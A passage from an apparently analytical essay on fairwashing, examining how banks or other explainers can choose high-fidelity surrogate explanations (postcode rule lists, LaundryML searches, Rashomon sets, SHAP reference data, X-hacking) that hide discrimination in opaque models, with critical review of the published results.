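else                                                    refuse
```

The list agrees with the black box on every person in town. To see how the two differ, someone has to change an applicant's group while holding the postcode fixed. Here are four applicants who all earn 25,000.

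| Group | Postcode | Does anyone like this live in the town? | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | yes | approve | approve |
| B | south | yes | refuse | refuse |
| A | south | no | approve | refuse |
| B | north | no | refuse | approve |

The black box's output depends on the applicant's group, while the surrogate's depends on the postcode. The auditor can't detect this difference with a test on the town's real applicants, however many it includes. A regulator who reads the surrogate can see that the south does worse and can work out who lives there, but she can't see that the bank takes applicants' group into account.

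Suppose a second bank in the same town has a black box that really does use postcodes, so when it publishes the same list, the list is correct. Both banks report a fidelity of 100%, so if a regulator believes the second bank, she is right only by luck. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about science. Two models may both predict a phenomenon perfectly while only one of them shares the phenomenon's inner structure. A scientist who happens to hold the right model has a true belief about that structure, but not knowledge, because everything she has checked would have looked the same with the other model. The paper is about models of nature, so it supports the point about banks only by analogy.

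Fidelity can therefore refute a surrogate but can't confirm it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies the premise behind using fidelity to test faithfulness. It calls this premise the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One direction is fairly safe. If a surrogate's decisions differ from the black box's, the surrogate has left out or changed something about how the black box decides. The postcode list is a counterexample to the other direction, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning.

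There is some evidence of the same split in working language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one, so their surrogates are other language models rather than short, readable lists. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes/no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence in its answer changed. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Every pair agreed less on the effects than on the answers.

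Much of the agreement on answers in this comparison arose because both models tended to be right. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, it dropped from 0.66 overall to 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was "false". When both models answered correctly, the result of the comparison could reverse. I take the study as a sign that shared answers are a poor guide to shared reasons, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the difference.

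### Proxies that are only mostly right

Few towns divide this neatly. Suppose instead that 95% of each group lives in its own district, and that 10% of the applicants in each group earn between 20,000 and 30,000, whichever district they live in. The surrogate now disagrees with the black box only about people who live in the other group's district and earn an amount in that range. They are 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, of the applicants, so the fidelity is 99.5%. The parity gap is 0.10 in the black box and 0.09 in the surrogate. The surrogate nearly reproduces the gap, but its explanation of the gap is as wrong as before.

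Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.2 covers this more common situation. It assumes a black box B that users would not trust if they could read it, and gives a condition under which a potentially misleading surrogate must exist:

$$L(E,B)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A\le\varepsilon_+$$

Every term is a rate of disagreement. An "acceptable" model is one that uses the desired features and none of the prohibited ones.

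- L(E, B) is how often the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the black box. This surrogate may use prohibited features, so the term measures what simplicity alone costs.
- ε_R, the *restriction error*, is how often the best acceptable black box disagrees with the real one. It is small when the remaining features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones.
- ε_A, the *acceptable relative error*, concerns surrogates for that acceptable black box. It is the extra disagreement that comes from requiring the surrogate to be acceptable too. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect it to be small, since there is little reason to need a prohibited feature when explaining a model that doesn't use one.
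- ε₊ is the most disagreement that users will tolerate.

The paper's definition of ε_A has the subtraction in the wrong order, which would make the term zero or negative, but the theorem holds once the order is corrected.

The proof uses the acceptable black box as an intermediate step. The real and acceptable black boxes disagree on only a share ε_R of cases, so the best surrogate for the real one disagrees with the acceptable one at most ε_R more often. Making the surrogate acceptable adds ε_A. Comparing the result with the real black box adds another ε_R, so the restriction error counts twice.

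In the town with the 95% split, a rule list allowed to use group can copy the black box exactly, so L(E, B) is 0. If nothing predicts group better than postcode, ε_R is 0.5%. The acceptable black box is itself a short list, so ε_A is 0. The sum is 1%, so the theorem guarantees that the bank can satisfy any audience that accepts 99% fidelity. The actual disagreement was lower, at 0.5%, which is possible because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

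The restriction error is the important term. Deleting race from a surrogate lowers its fidelity only slightly whenever the other features predict race well in the cases where race matters. Postcode, type of job and kind of housing may each predict race only weakly but together identify most people's group. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, a surrogate without race and gender had a fidelity less than one percentage point below that of one with them.

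Correlations between features also make it hard to tell an honest surrogate from a dishonest one. Zhao and Gordon point out that a predictor that never receives the sensitive feature can still be biased, because other features carry the same information. So neither a gap between the groups nor a high-fidelity surrogate that omits the sensitive feature is enough to establish whether the black box uses it.

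### Does a difference matter if no real case reveals it?

A bank could reply that this is a quibble. If two models treat every real applicant identically, nobody gains or loses by the difference between them, because the applicants who would reveal it don't exist. Engineers replace one program with another that gives the same outputs, and nobody calls the replacement dishonest because it calculates in a different order. On this view, a model's "real reason" is worth asking about only if it shows in the model's behaviour.

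I think this is a good objection to the idea that a surrogate must copy the inside of the black box. It is much weaker as a defence of the postcode list, because people use explanations to decide what to do next.

A woman in group B earns 25,000 and lives in the south. The bank refuses her and gives her the list. She sees that people in the north need only 20,000, so she moves there and applies again. The black box refuses her a second time because it does not use her postcode. Before the bank gave its explanation, the town had no applicant from group B in the north, so the explanation helped to create the case on which the two models disagree.

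A regulator can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If she believes the list, she may order the bank to stop using postcodes. The bank can comply without changing a single decision, so the gap will remain, whereas an order to stop using group would have removed it. Agreement on existing cases doesn't show what an intervention would do.

Researchers can test explanations directly by changing a model's inputs. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained models to predict house prices and wine quality, used LIME and SHAP to score how much each feature mattered, and then shifted one feature at a time. On average, between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero still moved the prediction or the explanation by more than the permitted tolerance. The study tested feature scores, not rule lists. The researchers also warn that such a result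 doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, since every feature may matter a little or in combination with others. But an applicant who took "irrelevant" to mean that she could change a feature without consequences would often be mistaken.

The bank can fairly reply that some invented cases are absurd, such as an 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job, and that it hardly matters what either model does with them. But an intervention is informative when the changed case could plausibly occur, and a person from group B could easily have a northern postcode.

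Populations also change without anybody intervening. Suppose the bank opens a branch in another town, where incomes are spread as before but half of each group lives in the north and half in the south. The black box still produces a gap of 0.10. The surrogate's fidelity is still 95%, but its gap is zero because postcode no longer predicts group. The surrogate's false reason now hides the black box's gap, and a regulator who relied on the perfect score from the first town would have had no warning.

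Testing the surrogate on fresh applicants from the first town would not have helped. Aïvodji and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 and found that fairer-looking surrogates kept about the same fidelity on people outside the suing group. But those people came from the same datasets, so the correlations between features were the same. The result shows that these surrogates aren't merely memorising their suing group, but not how they would behave where the correlations are different.

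In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates often matched a neural network's outputs closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than the network did, across both artificial and real regression tasks. Sometimes they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's output that the surrogates missed accounted for some of its predictive accuracy. The paper warns that this matters most when people use an explanation to judge how a model will generalise or how robust it is.

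The law can also treat the two reasons differently even when the decisions are identical. Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, from indirect discrimination, which is applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A bank can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct race discrimination has no such general defence. If groups A and B are racial groups, the black box discriminates directly, but the postcode list makes the discrimination look indirect. The bank could then argue that lending in the south is riskier, and the court would be assessing a justification for a rule that the bank never used.

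This argument is weaker when the proxy is perfect. In 1990 the House of Lords held that a council had discriminated directly on grounds of sex by giving free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A court might likewise find direct racial discrimination in a postcode rule that separated two racial groups exactly. The bank has more to gain from the looser proxy, where 5% of each group lives in the other district and the rule looks more like an ordinary rule about places.

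The remaining objection depends on what "every realistic case" includes. If it means the cases in the bank's files, a surrogate that agrees on them can be used to answer questions about those decisions and little else. That is sometimes enough, for example when a regulator only needs last year's approval rates. If it means every combination of features an applicant could have, agreement would be much more informative. Computer scientists call agreement on all possible inputs *functional equivalence*. The surrogate in the postcode case would fail this test on the two kinds of applicant who don't live in the town. A functionally equivalent surrogate would respond to moving house, and to a new town, exactly as the black box does, so an applicant would have little reason to care about any remaining internal differences.

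But a fidelity score doesn't measure this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most surrogates have to agree with the black box only on a finite set of cases. Full equivalence is manageable to check for two decision trees, by comparing their leaves, but how hard the check is depends heavily on the kinds of model involved. It also requires access to both models, and the applicants and the regulator have only the five lines the bank gave them.

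## How are favourable surrogates found, and how closely do they agree?

The bank has an advantage over its applicants and the regulator because it holds both the black box and the surrogate. It can automatically test any candidate list against the black box on as many people as it likes. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues published LaundryML, a program that does this, to warn of what a dishonest company could do. The program needs only the black box's decisions, so its user doesn't have to open or alter the black box.

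### Putting a price on the gap

LaundryML gives every rule list a penalty score and looks for low ones:

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{parity gap}+\lambda\times K$$

Disagreement is one minus the fidelity. The parity gap is the surrogate's own, measured on the suing group, and K is the number of rules, excluding the default line at the end. The explainer sets the two weights.

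The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fidelity the program will trade for a smaller gap. At β = 0 the program ignores the gap and searches for the list that agrees best with the black box. At 0.5 it accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of fidelity for each point taken off the gap, and at 0.9 it accepts up to nine.

Each rule adds λ to the score. When λ is 0.005, an extra rule improves the score only if it lowers the rest of the score by more than 0.005. If β is 0, the rule must correct the surrogate for more than one person in 200. Without this penalty, the program could keep adding rules that each fix a handful of cases, making the surrogate too long to read easily.

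Here are four candidates for the bank's ten applicants, scored with λ = 0.005. The small tree counts as a list of three rules.

| Candidate | Disagreement | Gap | Rules | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.215 | 0.365 |
| Five-line list | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.320 |
| One-line list | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
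| Approve everyone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.200 |

The tree wins at β = 0.2, although its gap is larger than the black box's 0.4. At β = 0.5 the winner is "approve everyone", which no regulator would accept as an explanation. The bank would probably like to show the one-line list, which halves the gap and still looks like a lending rule. But that list never wins outright. It only ties, at a β of about 0.32, so a program that printed only the winner would almost certainly miss it.

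### Fifty lists instead of one

LaundryML therefore prints many lists. It finds the best one by running CORELS with the new score in place of the usual one. CORELS builds lists one condition at a time. If the first few lines cause so many errors that no continuation could beat the best complete list found so far, it discards every list that begins with them. It has to discard many lists because 28 yes-or-no conditions can form 491,400 different sequences of just four.

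The program gets its further lists by taking conditions away:

1. Find the best list using all the conditions.
2. For each condition in that list, search again with the condition forbidden.
3. Print the best of the new lists, then forbid its conditions one at a time in the same way.
4. Repeat until there are enough lists. In the experiments, 50 were enough.

If the bank's best list used income and missed payments, the next searches would produce the best list without income and the best list without missed payments. The explainer can then choose the candidate whose reasons best fit the preferred story. Aïvodji and colleagues leave the final choice to other criteria or to a person who reads the lists and can reject any that mention race or look strange.

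### What LaundryML found

Aïvodji and colleagues tried the program on two public datasets. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 offenders from Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The black box was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy on the suing groups was 84% for Adult Income and 66% for ProPublica Recidivism.

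The search used six values of β and two of λ, and produced up to 600 lists per dataset. The chosen list was the one with the highest fidelity among those with at most half of the black box's gap.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Black box's gap | 0.13 (women and men) | 0.17 (black and white offenders) |
| Surrogate's gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Surrogate's fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |
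| FairML rank of the sensitive feature in the black box | 2nd | 5th |
| FairML rank of the sensitive feature in the surrogate | last | 13th |

FairML is an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. It ranked being male second for the income black box and last for its surrogate. The drop is unsurprising, because neither of the chosen lists mentions sex or race. An auditor who ran FairML on the black box would still find sex in second place, so the low ranking would fool only an auditor who could test nothing but the surrogate.

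Aïvodji and colleagues print both lists. This is the one for the offenders, with the conditions put into words:

```
if prior offences are 16 to 27                   then will reoffend
else if prior offences are 9 to 14               then will reoffend
else if age is above 45                          then will not reoffend
else if any juvenile offences of the "other" type then will reoffend
else                                                  will not reoffend
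```

The list predicts that a 30-year-old man with no juvenile record will reoffend if he has 14 or 16 prior offences, but not if he has 15. Anyone who read the list closely might question this, but it hardly affects the fidelity score because so few people have exactly 15 prior offences.

These figures come from a single split of each dataset, and they depend on how the data was divided. On the test set, a separate part of the same data, the black box's gap was 0.18 instead of 0.13 for income, and 0.13 instead of 0.17 for reoffending. The general result is more reliable than the exact numbers, because Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the income search in an appendix with three other types of black box and several other fairness measures, and found usable candidates each time.

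### Is 74.8% high?

Fairwashing is supposed to require high fidelity, but a surrogate with 74.8% fidelity disagrees with the black box on about one offender in four. For a yes-or-no prediction, answering either "yes" for everybody or "no" for everybody must match the black box at least 50% of the time, so the baseline for the surrogate's fidelity is at least 50% rather than zero.

A better comparison is with the rule list that the same program finds when it ignores the gap, at β = 0. The 2019 paper shows these lists only as points on a plot, where fidelity falls as β rises. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues used almost the same Florida records, with different black boxes and a larger set of conditions. Their rule lists agreed with the black boxes on 90% to 91% of people without a limit on the gap, and on 83% to 85% when the gap had to be at most half of the black box's. The limit therefore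 lowered agreement by six or seven percentage points. If the drop was similar in 2019, most of the missing 25 points came from elsewhere, probably from approximating a random forest with only four rules.

The list understated the gap by 0.09 and disagreed with the black box on 25% of cases. The bound from the previous section implies that a surrogate could in principle understate the gap by that much while disagreeing on 4.5% of cases or fewer.

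So 74.8% is not high agreement. A regulator who required 80% would have rejected this list, but also some honest short lists. The income result is stronger, but it too needs a baseline. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult Income earn more than $50,000, so a surrogate that predicts a low income for everyone would probably agree with the black box on at least three quarters of them, and it would have no gap. The chosen list should be judged by how far its 90.8% agreement exceeds that baseline.

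### One refusal at a time

The second version of LaundryML gives each person a separate explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues selected women for whom the black box predicted a low income and black offenders for whom it predicted reoffending, treating both predictions as refusals. They kept the 2,634 women and 285 offenders whose neighbourhood, the most similar tenth of the suing group, had a gap above 0.05. The program produced up to 50 lists for each person, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest gap among those that matched the black box's prediction for that person.

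In the income data, an agreeing list existed for 92.9% of the women at β = 0.1. The share rose with β to 100% at β = 0.9, where every one of the 2,634 women could have received a surrogate with a gap of exactly zero. For the offenders, the share was 100% throughout.

But the increase is suspicious, because raising β gives agreement less weight in the program and should make it rarer. It probably happened because a higher β steers the program towards "refuse everyone", which scores perfectly on any single refusal, as explained earlier.

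The score favours that surrogate heavily. Consider one woman at β = 0.9 and λ = 0.005, the price used in these experiments:

- A perfect copy of the black box in her neighbourhood inherits a gap above 0.05 and needs at least one rule, so its score is above 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.05.
- "Refuse everyone" has no gap and no rules. It disagrees with the black box only about the neighbours whom the black box approved, so its score is 0.1 times their share.

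"Refuse everyone" therefore beats a perfect copy whenever the black box approved fewer than half of the woman's neighbours. Aïvodji and colleagues don't say how many of their chosen lists were of this kind. But each neighbourhood contained hundreds of people, and a list that approves some of them and refuses others would approve women and men at exactly the same rate only by coincidence. It is hard to believe that coincidence produced all 2,634 gaps of zero. For the offenders, they report only that the gap at least halved, so those lists may have been real rules.

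Other researchers usually measure local fidelity more strictly. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, they commonly compute it over a neighbourhood of real or invented cases. The review also describes computing fidelity separately for each class when one outcome is much more frequent. Suppose a refused woman has 300 neighbours, of whom the black box approved 60. The surrogate "refuse everyone" scores 100% on her own case and 80% on the neighbourhood, which still looks high. Computing fidelity separately for each class gives 100% on the refused neighbours and 0% on the approved ones.

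The 92.9% to 100% range therefore shows how weak a requirement one-case fidelity is. It gives little evidence about whether an explainer could find a favourable local surrogate that also describes the neighbourhood well, which the 2019 experiments did not measure.

### A cap on the gap

In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues replaced the exchange rate with a limit:

$$\text{minimise the average loss between } c(x) \text{ and } b(x), \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{gap}(c)\le\epsilon$$

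The loss is a smoother version of disagreement, which makes training easier. The explainer sets ε to the largest gap the audience may see, then looks for the surrogate within that limit that agrees best with the black box. Among the four candidates for the bank, a cap of 0.2 selects the one-line list, while the weighted score could never pick it outright.

The researchers tried 300 different caps to find the best fidelity available at each size of gap. One run took about five minutes on a single ordinary processor. They needed no special software, because the task is the same as training a fair model on the black box's decisions, and tools for that already exist.

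They used four datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS (their name for the Florida records), Marketing and Default Credit. Marketing covers 41,175 customers whom a Portuguese bank phoned to sell them a deposit account, and Default Credit covers 29,986 credit-card users in Taiwan. They trained four types of black box on each dataset, including a neural network and a random forest. The surrogates explaining them were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. They repeated everything on ten random splits and averaged the results.

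In the main result, which is for logistic regression, fidelity stayed above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit when unfairness was cut to less than half of the black box's. The table gives the ranges for the parity gap across the four black boxes. The uncapped figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Aïvodji and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Groups | Black boxes' gap | Fidelity without a cap | Fidelity with the gap at least halved |
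|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | women, men | 0.16–0.17 | 94–95% | 92–94% |
| Marketing | aged 30–60, others | 0.09–0.10 | 97–98% | 96–97% |
| COMPAS | African-American, white | 0.24–0.28 | 93–94% | 81–84% |
| Default Credit | women, men | 0.02–0.03 | 88–92% | 91–94% |

On Adult Income and Marketing, choosing a favourable surrogate reduces agreement with the black box very little. An auditor who saw 93% agreement would have no reason to suspect that another surrogate could have reached 95%.

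On COMPAS, by contrast, halving the gap lowered fidelity by 10 to 12 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that fairwashing brings no important loss of fidelity. Decision trees did better on the same records, with fidelity of 87% to 89%, so an explainer free to choose the type of surrogate would use a tree, though even a tree lost five to eight points.

Default Credit is a weak test because the black boxes had gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04 on all four of the study's fairness measures, which left little unfairness for a surrogate to hide. The suing group had about 4,900 people, and in a sample that size, chance alone can shift a parity gap by around 0.01. The capped surrogates also have higher fidelity scores than the uncapped ones. A cap can only remove options, so the uncapped surrogates can't have been the best available.

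The high percentages on Marketing are also partly due to the data. Only about one customer in nine took the deposit account, so a surrogate that predicted "no" for every customer would probably agree with the black boxes on roughly nine customers in ten, again without any gap. Agreement of 96% is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

### Fairness measured against the wrong answers

The claim that fairwashing reduces fidelity only slightly rests mostly on the study's other three fairness measures, for which the reduction was close to zero even on COMPAS. These measures compare error rates between groups. *Predictive equality* compares how often the model predicted a positive outcome for people whose true outcome was negative. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison for people whose true outcome was positive, and *equalized odds* combines the two.

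The optimization problem, as Aïvodji and colleagues write it, uses the black box's own decisions as the true outcomes for the suing group. A surrogate that copies the black box perfectly therefore makes no errors in either group and counts as perfectly fair on all three measures, however badly the black box discriminates. Capping such a measure barely reduces fidelity because a high-fidelity surrogate already comes close to satisfying the cap.

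Their results support this. When they compared one surrogate with several black boxes on the same people, its equalized-odds score changed with the black box. If they had measured its errors against what actually happened to those people, the score would have been the same for every black box.

The study uses real outcomes to calculate error rates for the black boxes, but not for the surrogates. Testing whether a surrogate is "half as unfair as the black box" on these error rates therefore compares two different quantities, and a surrogate can pass without hiding any discrimination. The parity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't need true outcomes. It also gave the lowest fidelity on every dataset, so the minimum fidelities of 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% still hold.

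### New people and new black boxes

If a flattering surrogate agreed with the black box only on the people it was fitted to (the "suing group"), an auditor could expose it by testing it on others. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues had some hope of this because, in preliminary tests, fidelity was slightly lower outside the suing group. They took this as a sign that the explanation was tailored to that group.

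The larger study mostly removed that hope, since only a minority of its surrogates lost much fidelity on people outside the suing group. Those people made up 16.5% of each dataset, and neither the black box nor the surrogate was trained on them. An explainer could shrink the difference further by using existing training methods that keep a fair model fair on new data, since the same methods would keep a surrogate looking fair.

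Banks also update their models, and an old surrogate might no longer match the new model, which could expose the rationalization. To test this, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a surrogate to one type of black box and measured how often it agreed with the other three. In their example from Adult Income, a logistic regression that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with the other black boxes on 93% to 95%.

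That is close to what we should expect, because the black boxes agreed with one another on about 95% of people. If a surrogate and a second black box each disagree with the first black box on 5% of people, they can disagree with each other on at most 10%. So the surrogate's fidelity could not have dropped much below 90%, regardless of which explanation was chosen. A real update that changed many decisions would be a harder test.

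The example also used predictive equality, which has the weakness described above. With the parity gap capped at 0.05, Aïvodji and colleagues report fidelities of 90% to 92% on Adult Income, for both the original black boxes and the substitutes. On COMPAS, the surrogate must hide about four fifths of the gap to meet the same cap, and fidelity was only 72% to 75%. Some pairs of black boxes on COMPAS failed the test altogether. On Adult Income, an old explanation can therefore still fit the black box after an update, but on COMPAS its fidelity was already low before the update.

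### Repeats and extensions

The 2021 study repeats the LaundryML work broadly but not independently, because all four of its authors had also worked on LaundryML. In 2022 Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, compared flattering surrogates with honest ones to detect the flattering ones. No independent rerun of either search seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, nor has any version for text or images.

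Recent work has moved from searching for a convenient surrogate to tampering with the black box or the display used to explain it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which the owner rigs the black box against LIME and SHAP. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes a similar manipulation of an insurance model by Xin, Hooker and Huang in 2025. Insurers often inspect a model with a partial dependence plot, which shows how its average prediction changes as one feature varies. Drawing the plot involves running the model on many combinations of features that hardly any real driver has. The researchers changed the model's behaviour only on those combinations, so that the driver's age appeared not to matter in the plot while the predictions for real policyholders stayed almost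 the same. For image models, researchers have manipulated the pictures that are meant to show what parts of a network respond to.

The most similar practice is cherry-picking among counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income". There are usually many such changes, so the explainer can choose which one to present, as with rule lists. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies that choice and treats the fairwashing of surrogates as an established risk.

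*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and calls fairwashing a structural risk of every explanation constructed after the fact. The surrogate experiments support a narrower claim, that an explainer can usually halve the visible parity gap on tables of personal data with yes-or-no decisions. With logistic regression, this reduced fidelity by about half a percentage point on Marketing and by up to twelve points on COMPAS.

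## How much room does the explainer have to choose?

Finding one flattering surrogate proves that the bank had at least one such option, but not how many. With only ten applicants, we can count the options by hand. The simplest surrogates refuse everybody on the wrong side of a single threshold for income, missed payments, years in the job or debt. If thresholds that sort the ten applicants identically count as one rule, nine of these rules agree with the black box on at least eight applicants. Here are five of the nine.

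| Rule | Fidelity | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with less than 4 years in the job | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Refuse anyone with debt of 40% or more | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Refuse anyone with less than 3 years in the job | 0.8 | 0 |
| Refuse anyone with an income below 17,000 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Refuse anyone with an income below 30,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The black box's own gap is 0.4. The two income rules use the same feature and have the same fidelity, but a regulator shown the 30,000 rule would see the full gap, while one shown the 17,000 rule would conclude there was none.

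### The Rashomon set

Researchers call a collection like these nine rules a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In their 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues define the set as

$$R(\mathcal F,f^*,\tau)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le(1+\tau)\,L(f^*)\}$$

where F is the kind of model allowed, L(f) is the loss of a model f, f\* is a reference model, usually the best of its kind, and τ is a tolerance. For surrogates, the loss measures disagreement with the black box. The set then contains every surrogate that disagrees with the black box only slightly more than the best one does.

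The best single-threshold rules disagree with the black box about one applicant in ten. At τ = 1, a rule may disagree about two in ten, so all nine rules qualify, with gaps from 0 to 0.4. At τ = 0.5, only the two best rules qualify. Both have a gap of 0.2, so even an analyst who cared only about fidelity would halve the gap without intending to.

The set also depends on which models are allowed. A rule list with two conditions can match the black box on all ten applicants. It approves people with at least four years in the job, then people whose debt is at most 30% of income, and refuses the rest. Because the cutoff is a multiple of the lowest disagreement, which is now zero, the set shrinks to perfect copies, which all have the full gap of 0.4. Some researchers avoid this by including every model within a fixed margin of the best score.

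### The smallest gap at each level of fidelity

Nobody can list every logistic regression that agrees well with a black box, because the weights can take infinitely many values. To measure the explainer's room, though, it is enough to find the smallest and largest gaps in the set. Aïvodji and colleagues did this with Fairness in the Rashomon Set, a method that Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova published in 2021. It solves

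$$\text{minimise } \text{gap}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(c)\le v$$

The capped search in the previous section fixed the gap and looked for the best fidelity, whereas this one uses the limit v to fix the fidelity and looks for the smallest gap. Aïvodji and colleagues varied the limit to cover fidelities from 70% to 98%. They also kept the sign of the gap, so the search can go past equal approval rates to surrogates that make the black box appear to favour the group it actually disadvantages. Searching for the largest gap instead gives the other end of the range.

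For logistic regressions that explained a neural network, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. This fits the earlier searches, in which halving the gap lowered fidelity only a little on Adult Income but much more on COMPAS.

Aïvodji and colleagues don't say why the two datasets differ, but two reasons seem plausible from their figures. The neural network's gap was 0.16 on Adult Income and 0.28 on COMPAS, so a surrogate that halves it has to hide 0.08 on Adult Income and 0.14 on COMPAS. The larger gap makes a flattering surrogate harder to reach on COMPAS. It doesn't explain why the range is also narrower there, but the number of inputs may. A surrogate has 11 columns of data to work with on COMPAS, compared with 40 on Adult Income, which leaves fewer ways to change decisions in one group without also changing them in the other.

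The range of gaps measures the risk better than a fidelity score because it describes what the explainer could have shown. Suppose two banks each present a surrogate with 95% fidelity and a gap of 0.05. At the first bank, every surrogate of that kind with at least 95% fidelity has a gap between 0.04 and 0.07, so the regulator would have seen a similar gap whichever one the bank picked. At the second bank, the gaps run from 0.05 to 0.25, so the gap the regulator sees mostly reflects the bank's choice.

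A wide range shows that a bank could have chosen a misleading surrogate, but it doesn't prove that the bank did, since an honest bank may have the same options. The range also covers only one kind of surrogate and one measure of fairness, and it doesn't limit which reasons can appear in a surrogate, as the postcode list showed.

### Four levers besides the surrogate

So far, the bank has chosen among surrogates of one kind for a fixed black box. It can also change the explanation method or replace the black box itself.

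Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examine how much an explainer can gain from such changes. They call a context adversarial when the explainer and the audience have opposing interests, as when a refused applicant wants to contest the decision. They identify four levers.

The explainer can choose the explanation algorithm. For one person in the Adult Income data and one fixed model, Bordt and colleagues scored the same twelve features with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method based on DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual explanations. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit, while the DiCE method gave the most to the ninth.

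The explainer also sets each algorithm's parameters. LIME needs a width for its neighbourhood (σ in its formula) and a number of variations to try. A counterfactual method needs a way to measure how far a changed case is from the real one.

The third lever is the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates the cases it approves from those it refuses. Two equally accurate models can draw this boundary differently, especially in regions with few real people, and many explanation methods test the model in those regions. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, then showed that SHAP could explain the two models differently even for a person for whom they made the same prediction.

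Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. On German Credit, a dataset with 20 features for predicting credit risk, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of black box. When several were generated for a typical person from one model, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

Finally, some methods need reference data. SHAP scores a feature by comparing the applicant with other people, and the explainer chooses those people. In a toy example by Bordt and colleagues, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved nearly all the credit from one feature to another.

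The bank could use its choice of reference data to hide discrimination. Suppose its score deducts 10 points from everyone in group B. In the version of SHAP that Bordt and colleagues used for the toy example, the contribution of such a deduction is its effect on the applicant minus its average effect in the reference data. If half the reference cases belong to group B, the average effect is −5, so an applicant from group B sees that her group lowered her score by 5 points. If the bank compares her only with other people from group B, the average effect is −10 and her group's contribution is zero. The bank could defend this choice by saying that it compares similar people.

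Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can say which explanation is correct. This is convincing for the size of a feature's contribution, which is defined only relative to a chosen comparison. But it goes too far if it means that every question about reasons depends on the method. For example, if an applicant's group changes from A to B and everything else stays fixed, the bank's score either drops or it doesn't, whichever reference data the bank prefers.

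### Choosing the model itself

An explainer can also keep the same explanation method and look for a model whose genuine explanation supports the preferred story. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) describes how to do this with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that trains many models and keeps the best. The analyst runs the software, discards the models that predict worse than some baseline, and reports one of the rest because of its explanation. A drug company might look for an accurate model in which its drug has no link to side effects.

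The explanation of the chosen model may be faithful. If a bank finds an accurate model that doesn't use race, deploys it and explains it correctly, it isn't rationalizing. The bank would be deceiving people if it reported one model while running another, or if it presented the chosen model as evidence about the world while concealing that equally accurate models supported a different conclusion.

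The name "X-hacking" alludes to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only those with a statistically significant result. Twenty independent tests of a useless drug at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success. X-hacking also relies on selective reporting, but repeating the study may be less effective against it. A chance result tends to disappear in new data, while an X-hacked explanation can survive because the chosen model does predict well.

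Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal. Then the formula

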